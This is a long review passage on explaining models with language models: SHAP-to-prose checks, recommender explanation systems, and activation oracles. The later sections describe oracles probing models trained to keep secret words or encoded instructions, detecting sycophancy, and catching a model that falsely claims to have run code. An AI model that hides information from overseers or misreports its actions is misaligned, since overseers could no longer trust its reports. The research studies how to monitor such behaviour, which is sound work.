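A separate line of research turns SHAP tables for ordinary classifiers into prose and has developed much more direct checks. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced "SHAPstories", which GPT-4 wrote from SHAP values, and surveyed users' reactions to them. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) paired a writing model with a second language model that graded its texts. A typical text reported that a house's 2,090 square feet of living space raised its predicted price by about $16,400. The grader's accuracy ratings matched human labels in 96 percent of 50 test cases, after the researchers had explicitly told it to check the direction of each effect.

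Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, replaced the overall grade with three separate checks. A language model that has not seen the SHAP values reads the finished text and extracts what it claims about each feature:

- its rank, meaning its place in the order of importance
- its sign, meaning whether it raised or lowered the prediction
- its value, such as 48 months for the length of a loan

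A simple program then compares these claims with the table. For each of the three, the score is

accuracy = correct claims / claims the text makes

If a text covers four features and gets one sign wrong, its sign accuracy is 3/4. Swapping two neighbouring features in the order makes both ranks wrong, so rank accuracy would be 2/4. When the SHAP values behind 60 texts were scrambled to test the extraction, the method flagged all 60. It wrongly flagged one of 53 correct texts.

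Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied the same checks to five writing models. Each model explained 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission, using the top three features:

| Writing model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
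| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All the models copy numbers easily, but the weaker ones often get a feature's effect wrong. In about 86 percent of the sign errors, the model gave a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the loan data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described such cases correctly. It also named the checking account as the most important feature regardless of its actual rank.

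These errors are specific and plausible, so an applicant has little chance of spotting them. They can also affect some groups more than others. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini described it as hurting in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, and the model got the sign of the top feature right for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men.

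Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues showed more directly that prior expectations can influence a model's explanations. They reversed the signs in the feature-attribution tables, so that scoring goals seemed to lower a football team's chance of an award. The four models writing the explanations changed 15 to 31 percent of the signs back. With the original tables, the same models made sign errors in at most about 4 percent of cases.

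A short table can also lead a writing model to invent a reason. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that for a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three top features pointed towards passing. The threshold for assignment was a predicted failure risk of only 10 percent, so a student could exceed it even with three good features. Two of the writing models described strengths as risks, telling students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past".

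A program that can find these errors can also send the texts back for correction. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 texts, of which their checker flagged 30. After two rounds of revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three still had errors. When the researchers added a second critic to improve the prose's flow, 28 texts were still faulty. The second critic had suggested grouping related features, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes reversing an effect to fit common sense.

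### What the checks let through

A text can pass all three checks and still be vague. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, so a text that replaces "22 fouls" with "many fouls" keeps its full score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave missing values out of the calculation, so omitting them doesn't lower the score either. Zytek and colleagues do penalise omissions, through a separate completeness score. When they gave the writing model five hand-written texts to imitate, completeness fell from 4.0 out of 4 to 3.3 and accuracy from 4.0 to 3.1, while the score for style rose from 2.5 to 3.6. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the grader marking correct texts as wrong.

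Reasons are harder still to check. A SHAP table shows that a team's two goals raised its chance of an award, but not why the classifier treats goals that way. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompted their writing models to suggest why each feature mattered, and one wrote that scoring is "a key factor in determining a team's performance". Although the number of goals came from the case, the writing model supplied this reason from its general knowledge, and it would apply equally well to any other team.

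The researchers hoped to catch bad reasons with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is according to a language model. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 reasons they had deliberately made absurd. But it did not rise consistently when the writing models worked from tables with reversed signs, probably because they produced a natural-sounding reason for whichever direction they were given.

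Presenting feature attributions as a story can imply a false order of events. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that people understand connected causes better than lists of scores. In their example story about a loan, the classifier starts "by looking at the requested credit amount", and then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back. The story gets every sign, rank and value in the SHAP table right, but the table doesn't support this sequence because SHAP averages over every possible order of the features.

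### When the table itself is wrong

A text that matches its SHAP table is faithful to the model only if the table is faithful, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume it is. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the inputs, and the changed inputs must be the kind the model was trained on.

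Some ways of calculating SHAP values break the second condition because they separately vary features that always go together. FIRE has separate inputs for the number of a guest's reviews that mention breakfast and the sum of the ratings in those reviews. Varying one without the other can create a guest with no reviews that mention breakfast but a ratings total of 80 stars for such reviews. XGBoost will still produce a prediction for this impossible guest, and that prediction affects the SHAP values of real guests.

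A writing model could then report those values correctly and still mislead the reader. Changing a sign to fit common sense might happen to bring the explanation closer to what XGBoost had computed, but the prompt would contain no information about when to make that change.

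## Feeding user and item vectors into a language model

FIRE could describe its features in words because it built them from words. Most recommenders have only embeddings, which are vectors with unnamed entries. A language model can take such a vector as input in place of a word. This avoids the step of naming the factors, which loses information. But people cannot read the resulting prompt, so it is hard to tell how much information the writing model gets from it.

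### How a vector takes the place of a word

A language model first replaces each word, or fragment of a word, with a vector from a table. The table in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 50,257 rows, and in the smallest version each row holds 768 numbers. The rest of the network works only with these vectors. A researcher can therefore bypass the table and insert any vector of the right length, even one that matches no word, though the network needs training to make use of it. Researchers also insert activations into a language model this way.

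Li, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation*, built a system called PEPLER this way. Every user and every item gets its own vector of 768 numbers, random at first. The input for one training case is the user vector u, the item vector i and then the words of an explanation, w₁ to wₙ. The system learns to predict each word from everything before it, by minimising

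L_text = −(1/n) Σ log p(wₜ | u, i, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

At the start, GPT-2 is well trained but the vectors are noise. Li and colleagues therefore train the vectors alone while GPT-2 stays fixed, and then train both together. As an alternative, they give the vectors a second job, which is to predict the star rating that the user gave the item. Training then minimises

L_text + λ L_rating

where L_rating is the squared error of the predicted rating and λ sets its weight. The rating loss acts as a *regularizer*, an extra goal that steers what the vectors learn. In one variant the predicted rating is the product u · i, as in matrix factorization, and in another a small neural network computes it.

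The rating loss is PEPLER's only link to recommendation, and the default version leaves it out. In the matrix-factorization variant, the text was best at λ = 0.01, where the rating predictions were poor. Li and colleagues suggest using a different recommender for the predictions when deploying this variant. When Sani and colleagues tested the variant on hotels, its weighted F1 score was 0.31, compared with 0.74 for the neural variant. Using another system's predictions solves the accuracy problem, but PEPLER then generates the text from vectors that were not used to make the recommendation.

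### Reviews as training targets

PEPLER is trained on sentences from customer reviews, which average about 13 words. Sani and colleagues collected outputs from PEPLER and several other systems trained on reviews. PETER is an earlier, smaller network from the team that built PEPLER, ERRA also retrieves past reviews, and CIER is designed to match the tone of the text to the predicted rating.

| Recommended item | System | Output |
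|---|---|---|
| Hotel | PEPLER (matrix factorization) | good value |
| Hotel | PEPLER (neural) | the rooms are very nice |
| Hotel | CIER | the pool is a good size |
| Film | PEPLER (neural) | this is a great movie |
| Film | ERRA | it was a good movie |
| Restaurant | PETER | i'm not a big fan of the store |
| Restaurant | PEPLER (neural) | i'm not sure if i'll be back, but i'll probably not |

The restaurant lines read as if a customer wrote them after a visit. This makes no sense as an explanation, but it is what the model was trained to write. The target sentences come from reviews, which describe what someone thought after going, while the recommender made its prediction beforehand and from other data. Every target sentence would stay the same if the recommender were replaced with a completely different one, so the writing model can't learn from these sentences how the recommender works.

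There is also little text from which to learn each user's vector. The hotel data contain about 33 sentences per user, of which roughly 26 are for training. The 768 numbers in each vector must therefore be learned from about 340 words, many of them common ones such as "the", "room" and "nice". Most real customers write far less than the users in these datasets, which include only users and items with at least 20 reviews. Sani and colleagues blame this sparsity for the repetitive text, arguing that the vectors fail to capture fine-grained preferences.

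When vectors say little, likelihood training favours the commonest sentence. Suppose that among guests whose vectors look alike, 20 percent of the review sentences are "the rooms are very nice". Ten specific sentences, one of them about taking the boat into town, make up 2 percent each, and a long tail of rarer sentences makes up the remaining 60 percent. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these frequencies. A model that swapped two of them, giving the boat 0.20 and the nice rooms 0.02, would increase its average loss by

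(0.20 − 0.02) × ln(0.20 / 0.02) ≈ 0.41

per sentence. So the model learns that the stock phrase is ten times as likely as any of the specific ones.

PEPLER then generates text by *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable word at each step. If we simplify by treating a whole sentence as one choice, PEPLER always picks the stock phrase. The phrase appears in 20 percent of the reviews but 100 percent of the explanations, while the ten specific sentences, which together are just as common in the reviews, are never used. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities would include them, but the system would then mention the boat to guests without any sign that they cared about it or that the hotel had one.

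More informative vectors would help. Suppose the ten specific sentences come from ten equally large groups of guests, and each group writes its own sentence 20 percent of the time and never writes the others. Averaged over all the groups, each sentence has a frequency of 0.20 / 10 = 0.02, as before. A vector that identified the group would raise the frequency of that group's sentence to 0.20, the same as the stock phrase's. Averaging doesn't dilute the stock phrase, because every group uses it.

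The boat comes from a real review that Sani and colleagues print. All six earlier systems they tested, including both versions of PEPLER, generated text about the pool instead. This agreement suggests that the text reflects something true about the hotel, but this guest chose to write about the boat.

PEPLER receives no titles or descriptions, so any difference between two of its explanations must come from the vectors. About a quarter of its hotel explanations were distinct sentences. Li and colleagues also plotted the network's *attention weights*, which indicate how much it draws on each earlier position when it generates a word. After training, the network gave weight to the user and item vectors while generating "the hotel is very well located and the rooms are very comfortable". The vectors evidently had some influence, but the result was still a stock phrase.

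It is less clear how much of this influence is useful. PEPLER's hotel explanations mentioned the feature from the customer's own sentence in 7 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for NRT, an older system that wrote almost the same sentence for everyone. Raising λ to tie the vectors more closely to ratings didn't help either, since the text became less varied.

### Adding titles and profiles

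Ma, Ren and Huang (2024), in *XRec*, took their vectors from a recommender instead of learning them from review sentences. Their source was LightGCN, which treats users and items as points in a network and draws a link wherever a user has interacted with an item. It starts with a vector for each point and repeatedly updates it from its neighbours:

new eᵤ = Σ eᵢ / √(|Nᵤ| |Nᵢ|)

The sum runs over the items i that user u has interacted with, and |Nᵤ| and |Nᵢ| are the numbers of links that u and i have. Item vectors are updated the same way. After two rounds, a user's vector also reflects other users who chose the same items. LightGCN averages the vectors from all the rounds and predicts a score by taking the inner product of the user's and item's averaged vectors.

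These vectors each have 64 numbers, too few for LLaMA2-7B, the language model that writes the explanations. XRec converts them with a *mixture of experts*, which consists of eight linear maps and a small gate that sets how their outputs are blended. The converted vectors fill two reserved positions in the prompt. Ma and colleagues expected two positions to lose influence in a long prompt, so XRec also adds the vectors again at every layer. Training updates only the mixture of experts and leaves the language model unchanged.

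XRec's prompt also contains the item's name and a text profile of the user, which a language model wrote from descriptions of the items the user had chosen. For the training targets, Ma and colleagues replaced raw reviews with summaries by GPT-3.5, which they had told to explain why the user would enjoy the item. This removed the customer's voice but also some of the content. In their printed example, a diner complains of slow service at first, says that their fiancé loved the Mexican mule, and calls the food amazing. The summary praises "delicious food, great drinks, and cozy atmosphere". It leaves out the mule and the slow service and adds the cozy atmosphere, which the review didn't mention.

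Once a prompt contains titles and profiles, specific wording no longer shows that the vectors matter. Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec*", tested this by removing or replacing parts of the system. A Llama model scored how well each explanation matched the target in meaning, from 0 to 100. The results for Amazon books were:

| Version of XRec | Score |
|---|---|
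| Complete | 67.1 |
| Without user and item profiles | 64.9 |
| Vectors in the prompt but not added at every layer | 60.4 |
| No vectors | 57.8 |
| The same random vectors for every case | 57.3 |

The vectors' apparent contribution of about ten points, compared with only two for the profiles, may partly reflect a difference in training. The version without vectors had no training, because the mixture of experts was the only part that could learn. It had therefore never learned the form of the targets, and it often wrote advertising copy or began with "Sure!", while the complete system typically began with phrases such as "The user would enjoy".

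Using the same random vectors for every case is a better test because the vectors contain no information about the case, but the mixture of experts can still learn the usual form. The explanations regained the standard opening, but some began with strings of digits or broke off into fragments, which would lower their scores whether or not information about users matters. This version also stopped training early, and Mishra and colleagues scored it on only 300 cases. The ten-point difference therefore reflects both lost information and damaged text, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

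The same run shows that much of the specific wording comes from the titles and profiles. All 300 explanations were different, even though every one used the same vectors. For a novel about grief and art, the system wrote of a young boy's loss and survival, "intertwined with art, friendship, and the search for identity". It could have identified the book only from the title and the profiles. A system can therefore produce unique sentences without any information in its vectors, although Ma and colleagues had treated the uniqueness of XRec's sentences as a sign of a high degree of personalization.

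Ma and colleagues' own test on users with little data also suggests that XRec's text depends little on what the system has learned about a particular user. XRec's scores rose as users became rarer in the training data, and stayed at a similar level for users absent from it. The paper presents this as a strength, which it is for a service with many new customers.

Mishra and colleagues say XRec's biggest limitation is that it is completely independent of the recommender it is supposed to explain. A company can attach XRec to any recommender, but the vectors still come from LightGCN. If the company's own system makes an unusual recommendation, XRec has no information about why.

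### Training on the recommender's predictions

In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Vicuna-7B, to reproduce a particular recommender's outputs rather than reviews, and prompted it for explanations only afterwards. The recommender, SASRec, predicts a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. Vicuna learned to name the item SASRec would recommend next, rank items as SASRec would, and say whether SASRec would predict that the user would like an item. It was also trained to describe items and hold ordinary conversations, so that it would keep its general abilities.

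Lei and colleagues compared three versions:

- *Behaviour alignment* gives the language model the titles of the user's past purchases.
- *Intention alignment* replaces the titles with SASRec's vectors. A small network converts a user vector eᵤ of around 200 numbers to the length that Vicuna needs, computing GELU(eᵤW₁ + b)W₂, where GELU is a smooth function that lets the conversion be more than linear. The model also practises recovering the purchase history from the user vector.
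- *Hybrid alignment* uses titles and vectors together.

GPT-4 then rated explanations from 0 to 3, giving 0 whenever the verdict on the item disagreed with SASRec. The table shows the results for video games.

| Version | Like/dislike verdicts that agree with SASRec | Past purchases recovered from the vector | Rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna without this training | 50% | n/a | 2.07 |
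| Titles only | 84% | n/a | 2.32 |
| Vectors only | 94% | 12% | 1.67 |
| Titles and vectors | 92% | 13% | 2.52 |

The version with only vectors predicted SASRec's outputs best but explained them worst. The same was true for films and for games on Steam, and human raters ranked the video-game explanations in the same order. So the vectors contain a lot of information about what SASRec will do, and a language model can use that information, but it is bad at turning it back into a list of purchases.

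The explanation prompt asks for an account of the purchase history, and the model invents the details it lacks. One customer had bought a charging kit, two adapters and a Nintendo console. SASRec did not recommend the shooter *Far Cry 2*, and the vector-only version correctly predicted this. But it justified its prediction by citing a controller and a gaming keyboard that the customer had never bought. The invented purchases were similar to the real ones, so the vector had probably conveyed that the customer buys accessories. "You mostly buy gaming accessories" would have been a grounded explanation, and about as specific as the vector allowed.

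Adding the titles removes most of the model's need to invent. But the version with titles and vectors beats the version with titles alone by only 0.20 points on video games, 0.08 on films and 0.03 on Steam, and part of that gain may come from the combined version's extra training task. Lei and colleagues suspect the combined version relies too much on the text and makes too little use of the vectors.

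Lei and colleagues tested whether the system's explanations reflect SASRec. A second model predicted SASRec's score for each item from the explanation. On video games its mean squared error was 1.28, compared with 3.70 when the explanations came from the untrained Vicuna. However, the explanations shown in the paper open with "Yes" or "No", and the paper does not report removing these verdicts. The second model could guess from "No" alone that the score was low. The test therefore confirms that the system can predict SASRec's verdict, but not that the reasons it gives explain SASRec's score.

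Imitation leaves the same gap because two models can agree on every item for different reasons, just as the two hotel models in the previous section gave identical SHAP values. The version with titles explains the *Far Cry 2* verdict by noting that the customer owns nothing for the Xbox 360. That may well be the pattern behind SASRec's score, but the language model inferred it from the titles, as a shop assistant might.

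### Retrieving text instead

The language models in these three systems are far weaker than today's. A current model would no longer write "i'll probably not", but it would still have to draw specific content from the same vectors. Much of the work since 2025 no longer uses vectors as the main source of content and instead puts retrieved text into the prompt.

PRAG, an earlier system, bases its explanations on sentences from past reviews. Its hotel explanations mention details that a reader can check against a review, such as leaky showers and free WiFi. But they can also contradict the guest's own experience. For a guest who had stayed at a hotel several times and "never been disappointed", PRAG described a flooded bathroom, a blocked toilet and rude staff. Sani and colleagues call such text faithful to the data, as opposed to the model.

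Li (2025), in *G-Refer*, retrieves evidence from the network of users and items that systems like XRec compress into vectors. Li argues that language models struggle to use collaborative information in implicit form. G-Refer searches the network for relevant parts by both structure and meaning, prunes the results, and trains the language model to write from what remains. This evidence is closer to what collaborative filtering uses than another user's review is, but it still doesn't show which links determined a particular recommendation.

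*Retrieval-Augmented Recommendation Explanation Generation with Hierarchical Aggregation* (2025) retrieves relevant reviews by searching with either a learned vector or a text profile, and compares the resulting explanations. A GPT judge scored the explanations 0.6 to 2.6 percent higher when the search used the profile. This small difference provides no evidence that the vector held important information missing from the profile.

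Retrieval takes computing time, so some systems use it selectively. *X-KGRank* (Rajpurohit and Patel, 2026) retrieves paths from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, only for the less popular half of its catalogue. For popular items, the language model relies on what it learned in training. This is a reasonable way to avoid factual errors, since training data covers famous titles more fully. But, as with *Forrest Gump* in the film study, general knowledge of a title doesn't include why the recommender chose it for this user. In a trial on 16 cases, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.97 for explanation quality and one with 7 billion scored 0.94, although the smaller model was more prone to making up facts.

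In other recent systems that Wang and colleagues survey, a language model makes the recommendations itself. Such a system may have no separate user vector to pass on, and whatever determined the recommendation is somewhere in the language model's activations.

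## Asking questions about a language model's activations

If the model that writes the explanation is a copy of the model being explained, both use vectors of the same length and much the same meaning. The copy therefore doesn't need the extra network that XRec and RecExplainer used to convert a recommender's vectors. A researcher can also ask the copy, in plain English, what a particular activation contains.

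### How an activation oracle works

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced this task in 2024 under the name *LatentQA*, which is also the name of their set of training questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models on a wider mix of questions and called the results *activation oracles*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the explained model treats a film review as positive:

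1. Run the explained model on the review and save its activations at one layer, say layer 18, for three tokens (words or fragments of words).
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt and, after its second layer, add one saved activation at each placeholder.
4. Let the oracle finish its computation and write an answer.

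The oracle doesn't receive the words of the review. It has only the three vectors, the question and whatever it learned in training.

If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the saved activation, the third step replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors. For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 20), then v/‖v‖ = (0, 1) and h′ = (3, 9). A saved activation of (0, 200) would give the same result, because the formula keeps only the direction of v. This lets the oracle accept vectors from any layer without separate adjustment, but it discards anything that the explained model encodes in an activation's length. Karvonen and colleagues add v to h because overwriting h made the activations grow excessively during training.

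The training data contain about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about instructions.** These come from the LatentQA set. The explained model has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle learns to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?"
- **Yes/no classification.** Karvonen and colleagues turned seven existing datasets into questions, such as whether a statement is true.
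- **Neighbouring text.** The oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and learns to predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after them.

The neighbouring-text task supplies about 600,000 of the examples and is easy to expand because it needs no labels. But its correct answers are pieces of text rather than statements about what the model is computing.

### What the oracles recovered

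Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had gained a secret through further training. In one test, based on the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The word isn't in the prompt either, so an oracle can't find it by recovering the text. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier technique for reading a model's internals. On models that followed encoded instructions and kept them secret, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods of any kind on three of four such tasks, although they were trained only on activations from the original models, before those had any secrets.

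A harder test used models trained on biographies of 100 fictional people. The explained model received only a name, and the oracle had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for open-weight models were right about 14 percent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. An untrained copy of an open-weight model was right about 5 percent of the time. So oracles can recover information that is not in the input, but most of their answers here were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and often answer even when their confidence is low.

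A correct answer can also be unfaithful. In Anthropic's example, a model has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but has not combined them to reach that conclusion. An oracle might combine the clues itself and answer "Irish", which would be true of the user but would misdescribe the explained model.

### Training on the results of experiments

Another approach is to train on questions about the computation itself, using experiments to find the right answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for three kinds of question:

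- **What does a feature respond to?** A *feature* here is a direction in the activations that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, has isolated. If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description might be "city names".
- **What happens if one activation changes?** The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace an activation with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of". The writing model predicts whether the answer changes from "France", and to what.
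- **What happens if part of the input disappears?** The researchers remove a line such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question, and the writing model predicts whether the answer changes.

Questions about the activation and hint experiments leave little room for generic answers, because the prediction either matches the result or doesn't. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result for its own computations in 5 percent of the activation experiments and 9 percent of the hint experiments. Training raised these figures to 64 and 83 percent. But this method can't provide training data for every question a researcher might ask, because someone must already have a procedure for finding the answer.

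### Whether models explain themselves better

Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same experiments with Qwen3-8B. It reached only 54 and 58 percent. They attribute the gap to *privileged access*, meaning that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained for the same job. Their results for describing the internals of Llama-3.1-8B suggest where the advantage comes from:

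| Writing model | Descriptions of features | Descriptions of whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The first column is a language model's rating, out of 100, of how well the description matches a reference. The second is 100 times the correlation between the activity the description predicts and the real activity.

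Llama-3-8B did as well as the model being explained. The 70-billion-parameter model did much worse, but it made up a good part of the difference once the researchers trained a linear map to align the two models' activations. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this is a consequence of the architecture and not evidence of introspection, since a model with different activations must learn to translate the vectors before it can describe them.

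Better training can outweigh the advantage a model has in reading its own activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes models that reconstruct the text behind an activation and use it to answer questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outperformed Llama-3.1-8B at reading Llama's own activations. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.520 on activations from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 0.496 for an activation oracle built from the Mistral model itself. However, recovering text is only part of what an oracle should do, so these scores don't show that a different model can explain a computation as well as the model that performed it.

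The evidence is also mixed when models explain their behaviour without reading out a saved activation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour, given without training for the task, helped observers predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that models estimated their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, no better than they estimated other models' temperatures.

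*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports one of the largest advantages. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions in a separate role about its own conduct, such as whether it had falsely claimed to run some code. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of misconduct gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.907, an activation oracle scored 0.796, and two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. Lack of access to the internals doesn't fully explain the larger models' poor results, because a more capable model without the training scored 0.828 and, like them, had access only to the transcript.

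### Vague answers and recovered text

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models. They asked an oracle 77 questions about activations from 33 transcripts of a model reasoning about geometry, physics, logic and similar subjects. Claude Opus judged 38 of the 77 answers (49.4 percent) to be vague or generic. Many gave the gist of the problem but too little detail to be proved wrong.

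The more specific answers were often confabulations. When the explained model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in BANANA. It was right that the problem involved arranging objects, but it invented the objects, just as RecExplainer invented a gaming keyboard for a customer.

Jakkli and colleagues also suspected that many correct answers came from *text inversion*, in which an oracle recovers the text near an activation and reasons from it. If the text mentions modular arithmetic, an oracle can report that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty. Oracles should be good at recovering text because more than half of their training consists of predicting neighbouring text. The researchers therefore designed tests in which the nearby text would not help.

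In one test, the explained model had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict each answer before the model wrote it. The oracle's predictions included 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the oracle may be biased towards these numbers and rank the correct answer lower on its list of likely answers, a possibility they did not check rigorously. The explained model may also not have computed the whole answer yet, since it writes long numbers piece by piece.

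Another test used 25 pairs of problems, each with one version that could be solved and one that lacked necessary information. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its floor area. The researchers found 54 short, neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in responses to both versions. The tokens in each phrase were the same, but the activations could differ because of the earlier text. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information 59 percent of the time when nothing was missing, and it never identified what was missing.

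This is strong evidence that the oracle's answers followed the tokens, but weaker evidence that the oracle overlooked something in the activations, because the explained model might not have detected the gap in the problem. In a test of sycophancy, the oracle had to distinguish ten responses in which a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer from ten without such a preference, and its AUROC was 0.60. A simple classifier trained on the same activations scored 0.77, but this is probably too high because the researchers measured it on the classifier's own training data.

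The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of their answers were both specific and correct, and about 5 percent were left after the researchers excluded those that a language model could have given from the preceding text. The researchers also edited the reason for backtracking in 15 transcripts without changing the tokens at the point where they questioned the oracle. In one transcript, the model originally used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the point where it was questioned. Whenever an answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword like this one.

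Some results were more encouraging. The oracle picked the right reason for backtracking out of four choices in 66 percent of 15 questions. It also detected that the researchers had pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, even though the model's text had hardly changed. Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the released oracles are not ready to be general safety tools, but that the problems look fixable. Most of their tests were small.

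An oracle's accuracy can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an oracle that had to report, from the same activations each time, whether a model would recommend walking or driving. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 when asked whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". Random guessing would get at least 11 right about one time in ten, so the second result is only weak evidence that the oracle read the answer. But the first shows that a failure on one wording doesn't mean the information is absent.

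Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested activation oracles on a wide range of behaviours in models that had not been given a secret. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of such edits no better with access to an oracle than by reading the transcript alone. Two other tools that read activations didn't help either. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

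### Training oracles to be more specific

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced much of the vagueness to the LatentQA questions. These are often about details of a complicated prompt, which may be hard to retrieve from the activations. The oracle is still trained to answer, so when it can't retrieve the details, it can reduce its loss only by guessing or by learning what is usually true. PEPLER learned to produce generic sentences about nice hotel rooms for much the same reason. The questions are also more about the prompt than about the explained model's own reasoning.

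The replacement data begin with the explained model's written reasoning. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits a passage in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the explained model's activations on that part. The oracle then receives activations from the first part only. For example, the first part might end just before the explained model identifies a mistake, and the question might ask what it is about to reconsider.

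Bauer and colleagues measured progress with *AObench*, a set of tests that includes the Taboo game, several of the tasks from Jakkli and colleagues, and separate measures of vagueness and hallucination. They adjusted the scores so that zero corresponds to chance. Replacing the LatentQA questions raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. Other changes helped less:

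- Predicting neighbouring text in the explained model's own reasoning instead of in web pages raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274.
- Taking activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 added about 0.025, and using five neighbouring layers at once added about 0.05.
- Doubling the strength of the injection gave a small gain overall but reduced hallucination noticeably. In the earlier example, h′ would become (3, 14) instead of (3, 9).

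Together, the changes raised the score to 0.435. The vagueness score, where higher means more specific, more than doubled from 0.076 to 0.205, but many answers must still be vague.

Hallucination got worse at first. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to training on the new questions, which led the oracle to make more specific claims and so gave it more chances to be wrong. Suppose an oracle gives 100 answers, of which 50 are vague, 30 are specific and right, and 20 are specific and wrong. After retraining, all 100 are specific, with 70 right and 30 wrong. Hallucinations have risen from 20 to 30, but the error rate among specific answers has fallen from 40 to 30 percent, and the number of specific, correct answers has more than doubled. A score that counted only false statements would rate the older, vaguer oracle higher. With the later changes, the real oracle's score for avoiding hallucination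 rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent.

Giving the oracle more activations also reduced hallucination. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Some apparent vagueness may therefore come from giving an oracle too few activations.

Bauer and colleagues also argue that earlier tests underestimated the oracles because Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only half the time, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the response was sycophantic. The bias towards "No" does not fully explain the poor result from Jakkli and colleagues, because their 0.60 was also an AUROC. Jakkli and colleagues' test used only 20 responses, so chance may account for part of the difference.

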